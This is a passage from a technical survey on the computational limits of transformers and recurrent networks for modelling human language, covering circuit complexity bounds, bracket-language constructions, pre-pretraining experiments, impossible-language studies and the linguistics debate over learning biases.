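Interpreting repeated negation requires computing PARITY. A sentence that repeats "it is not true that" several times before "it is raining" has the same truth value as "it is raining" exactly when the number of negations is even. Nested uses of "both … and" and "either … or" are harder still. In "either both A and B or C", the words "either" and "both" work like opening brackets. Given the truth value of each simple statement, working out whether the whole sentence is true is the same task as evaluating a Boolean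 formula.

In the next table, each problem is the language of all texts for which the answer is yes.

| Problem | Hierarchy | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Do objects and verbs match in case (aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ)? | Mildly context-sensitive | AC0 |
| Does Ben have the book at the end? | Regular | AC0 |
| Does the statement hold after repeated negation? | Regular | TC0, not AC0 |
| Is everyone back in their own seat? | Regular | NC1-complete |
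| Is a nested "both" and "either" sentence true? | Context-free | NC1-complete |

The first problem is the highest in the hierarchy and among the easiest for circuits. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer can solve either of the last two problems in a single pass for inputs of every length, even though both are written in ordinary grammar.

### How deeply do clauses nest?

In real texts, clauses rarely nest in a way that requires much memory. Centre-embedding places one clause inside another, with words of the outer clause on both sides. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, examined 119 examples from seven European languages, including Latin, and found at most three levels in writing and almost no multiple centre-embedding in speech. The standard textbook type, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", did not occur. Karlsson suggests that multiple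 centre-embedding emerged with written language, in authors such as Aristotle and Cicero.

Embedding at the end of a clause is much freer, as in "the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat". According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, it has no grammatical limit, but writers avoid more than three levels in simple styles and more than five in complex ones, and each further level is about seven times rarer. Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, instead found no sign of a hard limit in large written corpora from 17 languages, and concluded that writers do not avoid deep embedding. They counted embedded clauses in general, so their result does not contradict Karlsson's limit on centre-embedding. Final embedding needs no stack, because nothing in the outer clause is left unfinished when the inner one begins.

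Karlsson's limit on depth conflicts with the argument from Swiss German, which depends on clauses being arbitrarily complex. We have to make the same assumption for both rankings. If we limit depth to show that a transformer can handle syntax, we can't also use Swiss German to show that syntax exceeds context-free power. But limiting depth is less drastic than limiting length, because sentences can still be arbitrarily long, and it becomes informative to ask how large a network is needed for a given depth.

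### Small networks for limited nesting

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies brackets of k types with at most m open at once. Each type can stand for a kind of dependency. In "the keys that the man holds are old", for example, the plural pair "keys … are" encloses the singular pair "man … holds".

This language is regular, but its automaton is very large, because it needs a state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With 100,000 types and a depth of 3, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences, so a network with one hidden unit per state would be impossible to build. Hewitt and colleagues instead use the hidden units as a stack with m slots, and store the bracket type in each slot with a short code. The networks need

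simple RNN: 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m hidden units

LSTM: 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m hidden units

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, log₂ k rounds up to 17, so a simple RNN needs 300 units and an LSTM 150. These networks generate the language, which means that they give every legal next symbol at least some fixed probability and every illegal one less.

No recurrent network can do much better, because it has to distinguish all kᵐ sequences of m open brackets. A network with d units of p bits each has at most 2ᵈᵖ possible states, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. In the example, the network needs at least about 50 bits in total. Sarrof and colleagues prove that state space models can also come within a constant factor of the minimum memory without simulating a stack.

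A transformer can use even less memory per token, because it can look back at the input. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions. The first recognises the language using hard attention and m + 1 layers. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. In `([]())`, the first layer matches `[]` and the inner `()`, and the second matches the outer pair.

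To skip matched brackets, a closing bracket gives each earlier position j the score

j/n − mⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 if that bracket already has a partner and 0 otherwise. When the last bracket of ([]()) looks left in the second layer, the four brackets in between all score below zero. The first bracket scores 1/6 and wins.

The second construction generates the language with softmax attention and only two layers, whatever the depth limit. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses it to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The number of entries in each vector is proportional to log k, compared with m log k for a recurrent network, but each entry needs about log n bits. Yao and colleagues prove that hard attention needs this much precision even for brackets nested two deep.

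In experiments, transformers with the position encoding i/n stayed almost perfect on strings longer than those in training, while transformers with the usual encodings did not generalise well. A language model generating text does not know the final length n, so this encoding is less natural for it unless n is a fixed maximum. The constructions show that small networks are enough, but training may not find them, as the failures on brackets of limited depth in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* showed.

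### From brackets to phrases

Human languages have categories such as noun phrase and verb phrase, and no visible brackets mark where a phrase begins and ends. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers that predict the possible next words for grammars whose parse trees all have the same depth d. Each layer processes one level of the tree. Attention collects the parts of a phrase, and the feedforward network looks up what they form. For example, an article and a noun form a noun phrase.

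The construction has d transformer layers, followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers that determine which words can come next. Let c be the number of possible tree shapes, M the largest number of rules at any level and B the largest number of parts in a phrase. Each transformer layer has c attention heads, vectors of length cd and M feedforward neurons. Each later layer has at most 4cBM² neurons. A finite automaton for such a grammar could need exponentially many states in d.

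The main weakness is the size of c, because the network needs a separate head for every tree shape. If each phrase can have two or three parts, there are 1,872 shapes at depth 3 and about 6.6 billion at depth 4. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight for real corpora. Their grammars also have no recursion, so each generates only finitely many sentences, and the network's attention weights depend only on position. The theorem explains how layers can build up phrases, but it does not show that a transformer of practical size can parse English.

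Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Nandakumar and colleagues discuss, are more encouraging. A 12-layer transformer learned to generate strings of up to 729 tokens from synthetic grammars almost perfectly. Linear tests could recover the phrases from its internal vectors, and some attention heads gathered information at phrase boundaries.

### How much can a single pass handle?

If centre-embedding and crossing have a fixed limit, syntax needs only finite memory, so the set of grammatical sentences is regular and in NC1. Whether a single pass is enough then depends on whether grammar ever requires counting modulo a number. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) note in *Mission* that linguists often consider rules based on counting words impossible in human languages. If, once any part of a sentence has been repeated enough times, one more repetition never changes whether the sentence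 is grammatical, the language is star-free and therefore in AC0. Hard-attention transformers and Mamba can then recognise it at every length.

Which languages a softmax transformer can recognise also depends on its positional information. Basic C-RASP cannot express the rule that a sentence must not contain "the" twice in a row, because this is the same problem as excluding two b's in a row. With access to neighbouring positions, C-RASP can express this rule, but it still cannot express every star-free language.

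These conclusions are about whether suitable weights exist. The automaton for a complete human grammar might be enormous, and the known small constructions cover only visible brackets and simplified grammars. Nesting of unlimited depth is still within TC0 if the words show where clauses begin and end. For ambiguous sentences, the answer depends on how much ambiguity the grammar allows.

Limits on embedding do not make meaning easier to compute in the same way. The story about swapped seats has no embedded clauses but can run to any number of sentences, so the TC0 bound still matters for it.

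## Which formal properties help a network learn human language?

Training a transformer briefly on strings of brackets often lets it learn English from less text. However, neither the brackets' level in the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy nor the existence of a C-RASP program for them reliably predicts how much they help. Experiments with altered versions of English suggest that networks depend heavily on how well the last few words predict the next one, which neither ranking measures.

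### Brackets before English

A network's inductive bias depends partly on its starting weights, so researchers can change the bias by training the network on a formal language first. *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023) compared three kinds of structure this way: nested brackets, crossing brackets, and a vocabulary in which a few words are very common and most are rare. The crossing brackets, which no context-free grammar can generate, gave the most useful bias for learning human languages.

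Transformers fail to learn many context-sensitive languages, so a higher level in the hierarchy cannot be all that matters. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed that a helpful formal language should have hierarchical structure, as human language does, and should also have a C-RASP program, because transformers tend to learn languages with C-RASP programs in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. They call this the expressivity hypothesis.

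To test it, they trained transformers with 160 million parameters on one of four formal languages, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then on 10,000 steps of English web text, about 665 million tokens. They tried four pre-pretraining durations for each formal language, from 500 to 4,000 steps, and compared the languages at their best durations. The controls either skipped pre-pretraining or replaced the formal language with random bits, random integers, or 500 steps of other English text from the same source.

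The table gives three kinds of score. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts English text. The grammar score is from BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Retrieval loss measures how poorly the model predicts a list of nouns when a text repeats it.

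| First stage | Hierarchy | C-RASP program? | Loss | English steps saved per step | Grammar, % | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Context-free | Yes | 3.760 | 3.01 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| Dyck-k | Context-free | No | 3.743 | 3.57 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Context-sensitive | Yes | 3.741 | 7.15 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| ww | Context-sensitive | No | 3.792 | −0.25 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
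| None | | | 3.780 | | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| English | | | 3.754 | 6.65 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Random integers | | | 3.798 | −5.97 | 71.2 | 3.409 |
| Random bits | | | 3.810 | −6.60 | 71.2 | 3.416 |

As the hypothesis predicts, k-Shuffle Dyck gave the lowest loss and saved the most English per step, while the copy language ww was slightly harmful. Hu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model. With k-Shuffle Dyck, the model needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1.63 billion. This 33% saving comes from a single run.

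The rules of k-Shuffle Dyck seem to matter, not only its surface statistics. Hu and colleagues generated random strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as k-Shuffle Dyck. These strings all helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, although those that matched its triple frequencies came closest.

### Does C-RASP explain the gains?

The evidence for the C-RASP condition is much weaker than the evidence for hierarchical structure. Dyck-k has no C-RASP program, yet it led to a lower loss than Dyck-1, which has one, and almost the same loss as k-Shuffle Dyck. The gap of 0.002 is far smaller than the margins of error, about 0.015. Dyck-k and k-Shuffle Dyck both saved about 3,570 steps of training on English, but Dyck-k needed a first stage of 1,000 steps and k-Shuffle Dyck only 500. The case for C-RASP therefore depends on k-Shuffle Dyck's shorter first stage and better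 retrieval score.

The four languages also differ in vocabulary size. Dyck-1 uses only two symbols and the others use 128, which could explain why Dyck-1 helped less than Dyck-k. The copy language has neither a C-RASP program nor hierarchical structure, so its failure is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't show which condition matters.

Another complication is that the training strings have limited bracket depth. The code for k-Shuffle Dyck never leaves more than 16 brackets open, and Hu and colleagues matched the distribution of depths across the three bracket languages. With such a limit, Dyck-k has a C-RASP program, which keeps a separate balance for each type of bracket at each depth. The program is large, with 1,024 balances for 64 types and 16 depths, but its existence means that the training strings alone do not put the language outside C-RASP.

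In the control with English text, 500 extra steps saved about 3,300 later steps, almost as many as k-Shuffle Dyck did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from starting training twice, since the learning rate rises gradually from zero at the start of each stage. This can't be the whole explanation, because random strings made the loss worse.

The grammar scores do not clearly support the hypothesis. All four formal languages raised the scores, including the copy language, which was slightly harmful in other respects. The gains were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, smaller than the margin of error for the baseline alone, which was 1.1.

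### Do the bracket heads carry over?

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the network still uses what it learned from brackets after learning English. After the first stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting k-Shuffle Dyck. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half by replacing each head's output with its average.

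With only the bracket heads, the network predicted English and judged grammar better than with a random half of its heads or with the half that had mattered less for brackets. It still did worse than the full network, especially on word forms. The first stage of training therefore has a lasting effect on which heads the network relies on. It is less certain that these heads do the same job in English as they did with brackets. Heads that specialise early could also stay important because later training builds on them, whatever they first learned to do.

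### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) found a clearer exception to the C-RASP condition in their language MP-STRUCT Core. It adds markers that show which opening bracket each closing bracket belongs to, which can be unclear in k-Shuffle Dyck. In `([(]))`, for example, two round brackets are open when the first closing round bracket appears. MP-STRUCT Core has no C-RASP program, but it saved 31% of the training steps for a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 29% for k-Shuffle Dyck. This difference is well within the variation across three runs. Dyck-1, which meets both of Hu and colleagues' conditions, gave no consistent gain at this size.

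The gains also vary with the details of training. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested Dyck-k and k-Shuffle Dyck on English and five other European languages, with three random seeds for each set-up. For their smallest models, results improved in all three runs in seven of the eight English set-ups. Of the 40 set-ups for the other five languages, only 13 improved in every run, while 21 improved in some runs and worsened in others, and 6 worsened in every run.

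Riazhskykh and colleagues expected k-Shuffle Dyck to help most with texts that contain many crossing dependencies, but they found no stable correlation. With one of their two tokenisers, Dyck-k usually helped more than k-Shuffle Dyck, the opposite of what the C-RASP condition predicts. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about whether nesting or crossing helps more.

All these models were small and trained on little text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using up to 100 billion tokens in some runs. The benefit of k-Shuffle Dyck persisted at this larger scale. On one mixture of texts, a model with 3 billion parameters that trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline averaged 62.0 after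 84 billion. A first stage of ordinary text made little difference in these experiments, so the gain does not come from simply having an extra stage of training.

The models did not become reliably better at grammar, though. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, and the improvement on BLiMP exceeded the fluctuations during training in only one. Retrieval of repeated lists improved in all 12, and the improvement exceeded the fluctuations in seven.

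Training first on a task without any formal grammar worked about as well as training first on brackets. In this task, the model predicts successive states of a cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its neighbours. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the bracket language k-Shuffle Dyck and 0.9 for MP-STRUCT Core. Training first on Set, a task that requires copying a list without its duplicates, lowered the score by 7.2 points.

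Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the first stage teaches models to find a specific earlier position, and that this ability helps with long texts. Matching brackets and predicting a cell both require it, whereas they argue that Set only requires remembering which symbols have occurred. Their retrieval results fit this conclusion, but the argument about Set is less convincing, because a model also seems to need to find its place in the input to write the remaining symbols in their original order.

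Practice in retrieval may be necessary for a model to get better at predicting English, but Hu and colleagues' results for the copy language suggest that it isn't sufficient. Copying depends entirely on finding earlier positions. Training on ww improved retrieval about as much as training on Dyck-k, but it left the model slightly worse at predicting English.

### Altered versions of English

Another kind of experiment keeps the network the same and changes the language. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that studying language models reveals nothing about human language, because the models learn real languages no more easily than languages that no human could learn. Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on English and on versions of English altered by fixed or random rules. They used five random seeds for each version.

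Shuffling each sentence at random gave the highest perplexity. Using the same shuffled order for all sentences of the same length gave somewhat lower perplexity. English was easier to learn when words were shuffled only within small windows than when whole sentences were shuffled, and smaller windows made it easier than larger ones. Reversed English was almost as easy to learn as ordinary English.

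The smallest differences involved a counting rule for placing a separate marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural. The marker comes directly after the verb in the control version, and four words or four tokens later in the others. Overall perplexity hardly changed, but it is a coarse measure for a rule that affects only one token per verb. When Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone, the models predicted them best in the control version.

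The two rankings cannot explain these differences. Reversing every string leaves a language in the same class on both, and a marker that comes four words late only requires an automaton to have more states. The version that was hardest to learn, among those with a fixed rule, gave each sentence length its own shuffled order. This does not change the circuit class if the circuits can be non-uniform, because the shuffle only rewires each circuit's inputs.

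### What do the altered languages show?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the same results count against language models. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the altered versions almost as easily as English. The random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and the version with one word order for each sentence length amounts to many random languages at once, so any learner would find them hard. In their view, a model of human learning should fail on every language that humans cannot learn, so success on some of them is enough to rule it out.

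Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the original experiment, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered version was harder to learn than English. They claim only that some of the biases of language models suit human language, not that the models share all human biases. They also question whether people can learn only possible languages. In a 2003 study, people learned an artificial variant of Italian with impossible rules about as quickly and as well as real Italian.

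English was always easiest to learn, but sometimes only by a little, so both sides are right about the data. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) also tested a rule that placed a negation according to whether the number of words was even or odd. On one of two datasets, GPT-2 learned this rule almost as easily as English. Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, so this is weak evidence.

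The linguist Tim Hunter objected more specifically in 2025 that the experiment never compares a counting rule with one based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. The control version doesn't provide this comparison, because its marker is also a fixed distance from the verb (zero words). A better control might put the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", that is four words after the verb, so the two rules agree, but they would give different results if the object were longer or shorter.

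Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, accept that constituents are important here and note that Hunter has proposed new pairs of languages to test this. They argue that both matches and mismatches with human learning are useful if researchers state how a model's property corresponds to something in human cognition. Without Hunter's comparison, however, the results are evidence of a preference for nearby dependencies, not for rules based on phrases.

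### Local predictability

Kallini and colleagues suggested that the relevant bias is towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol y when only the previous m − 1 symbols, c, are visible:

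Hₘ = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

Suppose a language consists of strings of the form xxyy, where x and y are random bits. If we ignore the ends of the strings, a symbol equals the one before it 5/6 of the time, so the 2-local entropy is about 0.65 bits. Swapping the two middle symbols gives xyxy, in which the previous symbol doesn't help predict the next one, so the 2-local entropy rises to 1 bit. A string in either language still carries two bits of information.

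Someya and colleagues applied reversible changes of this kind to a corpus of about 200,000 newspaper sentences. A learner that captured the language perfectly would predict every version equally well, so any difference in prediction comes from the learner. Reversible changes also avoid a problem with the random shuffle, which is harder to predict even for a perfect learner.

| Version | Example of new order for 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 4-local entropy |
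|---|---|---|
| Original English | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 2.98 |
| Shuffled within windows of three | 3 1 2 5 6 4 | 3.68 |
| Even positions first | 2 4 6 1 3 5 | 3.76 |
| One shuffled order per length | 4 1 6 2 5 3 | 4.60 |

Across 124 versions of the corpus, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well both transformers and LSTMs predicted the text. It could also explain why GPT-2 learned reversed English so easily. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, so it hardly changes how predictable each word is from the words next to it.

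In a second experiment, Someya and colleagues generated artificial languages from 225 random finite automata with probabilities on their transitions, in nine groups with different numbers of states and symbols. They trained networks on strings from each automaton and measured how far the networks' predictions were from the true probabilities. Within each group, errors tended to be larger for automata with higher local entropy. The correlation between 3-local entropy and error ranged from 0.37 to 0.86 for transformers, with a median of 0.74, and from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs, with a median of 0.40.

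Formal classes that classify sets of strings cannot account for these differences. Each automaton gives every symbol a nonzero probability in every state, so it accepts every possible string over its alphabet. Languages with the same alphabet therefore differ only in how likely each string is. The automata may still differ in how hard their states are to track, and for a given alphabet, errors were larger when there were more states.

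The correlations in the second experiment are much weaker than those for altered English, especially for LSTMs, so local entropy only partly explains how hard a language is to learn. Someya and colleagues note that their results are correlational and do not test for a bias towards hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald list low sensitivity as another bias that suits human language.

Local entropy also cannot explain a preference for English over its reverse, because the two are almost equally predictable from nearby words. A first stage of training can strengthen that preference. Mita and colleagues designed a fuller version of their artificial language, called MP-STRUCT, with phrases, agreement and words that move to the front of the sentence. Models trained first on MP-STRUCT had more difficulty with reversed English, relative to ordinary English, than models trained first on k-Shuffle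 Dyck. MP-STRUCT saved as much training as k-Shuffle Dyck, but its models scored 75.5% on BLiMP, no better than the 75.8% of models without a first stage.

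## Do the limits matter for modelling human language?

The TC0 bound probably does not explain why transformers learn human language so well, and in practice it does little to limit how well they can model the grammar of single sentences. It matters more for long texts whose meaning depends on the order of many events. Linguists also disagree about whether hard limits on what a learner can represent explain anything about language.

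### A large hypothesis space with a soft bias

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make the main case against hard limits in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Linguists usually place human language on the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy or an extension of it, whereas transformers and state space models fall into classes defined by circuits. Futrell and Mahowald regard the two rankings as orthogonal, so they conclude that any biases that help or hinder these networks in learning language probably come from something other than the networks' expressive limits.

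They argue against a long tradition in linguistics. Many grammars fit any given set of sentences, so a child needs some reason to prefer one. Chomsky and others proposed that children are born with restrictions, called Universal Grammar, on which grammars they can learn. These restrictions would also explain why human languages resemble each other, since no one could acquire a language outside the permitted set.

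Machine learning once relied on similar reasoning. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as it starts to memorise its training examples. In the late 2010s, researchers found that the error can fall again if the network keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. Futrell and Mahowald explain this with a soft bias. A large network can represent a huge range of hypotheses, but training steers it towards simple ones.

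Curve fitting gives an analogy. A learner restricted to straight lines can never fit a parabola, but one that can use any polynomial, with a preference for small coefficients on the higher powers, can fit a parabola when the data require it and otherwise stay close to a line. If language learning works like the second learner, hard restrictions on grammars could still explain what human languages have in common, but they are no longer logically necessary.

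The claim that the rankings are orthogonal does not by itself establish the conclusion about transformers, because a limit on one ranking can still suit human language. For example, no known language makes a word well formed only if it contains an odd number of some sound. A hard-attention transformer cannot express this rule, a form of PARITY, for words of every length, so its expressive limit would be a useful bias. Softmax transformers are better evidence for the conclusion. They can express PARITY but almost never learn it in a form that works on longer inputs, so this bias must come from how they learn.

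Although C-RASP is an expressivity class, it predicts fairly well what transformers learn. This seems to be because its programs correspond to simple networks, not because transformers cannot represent anything outside the class. Bowers and Mitchell dispute the premise that the biases of these networks suit human language at all.

### Does every learner have hard limits?

In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, a commentary published with the article, Heinz and Rawski reject the contrast between hard and soft biases. They argue that every learner has a fixed set of computable hypotheses. The theory behind soft biases also assumes that the training examples are independent samples and that the penalty for an error has an upper limit, and its measure of simplicity depends on the network's architecture. In their view, these are hard biases presented as soft ones. They add, citing David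 Wolpert, that a bias is justified only as far as it matches the tasks the learner will face. It is therefore not enough to say that language is compressible and that networks prefer simple hypotheses.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that this use of "hard" makes the claim trivial. No learner can consider an uncomputable hypothesis, so all learners have a hard limit in that sense. The surprising discovery was that such limits affect generalisation less than the learner's preferences among the hypotheses it can consider.

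One way to test whether a limit causes a bias is to remove the limit and see if the bias remains, as it does for PARITY in softmax transformers. Transformers also learned the shuffles of five cups at a length of 100 despite the TC0 bound. These cases support Futrell and Mahowald. But Heinz and Rawski are right that a soft bias needs to match its task. A preference for low sensitivity helps only if human language has low sensitivity. Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence that it does, but theorems about transformers can't establish this fact about language.

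Double descent is also weaker evidence than it first seems. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge in a note that in some settings, with the right regularisation, a model performs best when its size is balanced against the amount of data. Heinz and Rawski cite work that questions how researchers count a model's parameters in double descent experiments.

### How much restriction does learning need?

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a learner with limited data and time has to search a restricted set of hypotheses. They base this on computational learning theory, which finds a trade-off between the range of languages to be learned, the kinds of data the learner must cope with, and the time and memory it may use. Chater and Vitányi (2007) showed that an ideal learner can learn any computable language from examples alone if a computable random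 process generates the examples, but this learner has to make calculations that no computer can carry out.

Neither ranking provides the restriction that this argument requires. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples, however many it sees. Suppose a learner can identify each of the finite languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on. We show it only the string a until it guesses {a}, then aa until it guesses {a, aa}, then aaa, and so on. The examples it sees are exactly the strings of the infinite language of all non-empty strings of a's, but the learner never settles on that language because it keeps changing its guess.

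All the languages in this proof are regular and in AC0, so they belong to every class in both rankings. Restricting a learner to one of these classes therefore does not solve the problem. The learner needs either a much smaller set of languages, which may contain some but not all of the languages at several levels of each ranking, or a preference among the languages in a large set.

Language models also train on far more language than children hear. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which a child would need about 30,000 years to hear at that rate. The success of such models therefore does not show that a weakly biased learner could learn language from as little input as a child gets. Futrell and Mahowald accept the gap but see no evidence that built-in grammar is the main thing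 missing. Networks that build sentences as trees learn from somewhat less text, but they still need far more than a child does.

Kodner and colleagues also argue that a model can predict well without explaining anything. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles at first predicted the planets' movements better than Copernicus's theory did. Similarly, a network may give "she walks" a higher probability than "she walk" without explaining why only the first is grammatical. Minimalism, a theory in Chomsky's tradition, proposes that the verb copies features such as person and number from its subject, which is located through the sentence's tree structure. The theory therefore predicts that no language makes the verb agree with whichever noun comes third.

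This prediction does not depend on the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy. A finite automaton can count to the third noun, so the missing rule is in the hierarchy's lowest class. The argument is a good reason to value theories of sentence structure, but not to prefer a ranking by grammars to a ranking by circuits.

### Sentences are short

One objection to both rankings is that people speak in short sentences, and a theorem about unlimited length does not prevent a network from handling every sentence anyone will ever say. For transformers, this objection is largely right. Hahn stated the original limits for networks whose number of layers or heads does not grow with the input, so a large enough network can avoid them at any fixed length. A tree with six levels can combine the effects of 40 words. If each level took three layers, the network would need 18, and large language models have dozens.

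The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy makes the same idealisation, but some of its bounds are still informative when length is limited. A finite automaton that recognises the copy language ww on strings of 40 bits needs more than a million states, because it needs at least one for each possible 20-bit first half. No known theorem gives a comparable figure for the size of a shallow threshold circuit that solves the S5 word problem for 40 shuffles.

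Linguists have a further reason to look beyond the sentences people use. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People find such sentences gradually harder with each level of embedding, and the difficulty also varies with details such as whether the most deeply embedded noun is a pronoun. "John ate apple the", in contrast, is simply wrong. A grammar with no depth limit, used by a speaker with limited working memory, explains this difference, while a grammar that banned deep embedding would not.

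Ziv and colleagues find no similar division between competence and performance in current language models, because they see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how these models behave. This claim may be too strong, because writing out intermediate steps gives a transformer both more time and an external memory. An experiment could test whether these steps help with deeply nested sentences, and whether errors increase gradually with depth, as they do in people.

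The objection is weaker for whole texts, such as the story about swapped seats, because they can contain hundreds of short sentences. A large network may still have enough layers for texts this long, but it may not have learned a method that works on them.

### Does a weak model's success mean that language is simple?

Hahn suggested that the success of transformers, despite their limits, may mean that natural language can be approximated by models too weak for the formal languages that linguists usually assume. Futrell and Mahowald report a related argument by Stephen Wolfram, who takes the success of language models as proof that language has structure that makes it compressible. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is compressible in this sense. It is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever, so we can tell that the millionth decimal is 4 without calculating the ones before it.

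Hahn's suggestion is about how well a model can approximate human language, and it does not imply that human language belongs to a low complexity class. A model can predict English very well without being able to tell every grammatical sentence from every ungrammatical one. If one sentence in ten thousand required unlimited state tracking, a model that guessed on those sentences would have almost the same average score as a perfect one.

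Tests of grammar can also be too easy. Kodner and colleagues examined the subject–verb agreement examples in BLiMP, the test made of sentence pairs. In two thirds of them, the verb comes directly after its subject, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children". In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb still agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get every example right with the rule "agree with the leftmost noun", which uses no hierarchical structure, so a perfect score would not show that English agreement is that simple.

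The premise that transformers are weak has itself become less secure since Hahn's paper, whose strongest results concerned only hard attention without written steps.

A language's compressibility also does not determine its place on either ranking. Suppose a text lists a thousand shuffles of five cups and then gives the final arrangement. The arrangement is completely predictable, and a very short program can calculate it, but TC0 circuits cannot do this for lists of every length if TC0 ≠ NC1. The success of language models is good evidence that ordinary text contains many regularities that networks can find. To learn whether it also contains hard computations, researchers would have to test sentences that easier rules cannot handle.

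A model's success is also weak evidence about how people process language. Kodner and colleagues give the example of two clocks that look identical, one digital and one analogue. If we know only how the digital clock works, we cannot conclude that the analogue one works the same way. Human-like behaviour supports a network as a model of the mind only if there are other reasons to think the network and the mind work alike.

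### Strings, structures and probabilities

Both rankings classify sets of strings, but a speaker also knows how the words in a sentence fit together. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, argue that the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, while language models analyse "flattened" strings of words. If this structure is the most important part of language, a theorem about strings could miss it.

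English questions depend on sentence structure, which a string of words does not show. To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, English speakers move "can", the auxiliary of the main clause, to the front. A learner could instead move the first auxiliary, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Children do not seem to seriously consider this rule. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that languages with such unnatural rules are also context-free. A formal version of Minimalism can generate every context-free language, including these, so its place on the hierarchy does not explain why human languages avoid such rules.

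Limits on recognition nevertheless also limit parsing. A network that gave the correct tree for every grammatical sentence, and an error signal for every other string, would also recognise the language. If no single-pass transformer can recognise a language at every length, none can parse it in this sense either. But recognising a language does not guarantee correct trees, as the context-free rules for the Dutch clauses showed.

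Bolhuis and colleagues go further and conclude that language models are useless for linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can train on strings and still represent structure, just as children learn structure from a continuous stream of sound without hearing trees. Probabilistic context-free grammars, for example, build trees and give each string a probability. Theory therefore does not rule out structure in a language model, so researchers have to look for it in the network's internal vectors.

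Probability creates a separate problem for the theory. GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. It gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, roughly 64 times higher, because its words are more common. Any probability threshold that accepts the first string therefore also accepts the second. According to Ziv and colleagues, people often distinguish what is likely from what is correct. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake, while the sentence about the mouse is unlikely but grammatical.

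Softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so a language model never rejects a string outright, and theorems about accepting and rejecting strings do not translate directly into theorems about language models. The limits still apply when the right probability depends on a hard computation. After a list of shuffles, for example, a perfect model would give the correct final arrangement a probability close to 1, which a single-pass transformer cannot do at every length if TC0 ≠ NC1. How much this harms its predictions overall depends on how often such texts occur.

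### Neurons as threshold gates

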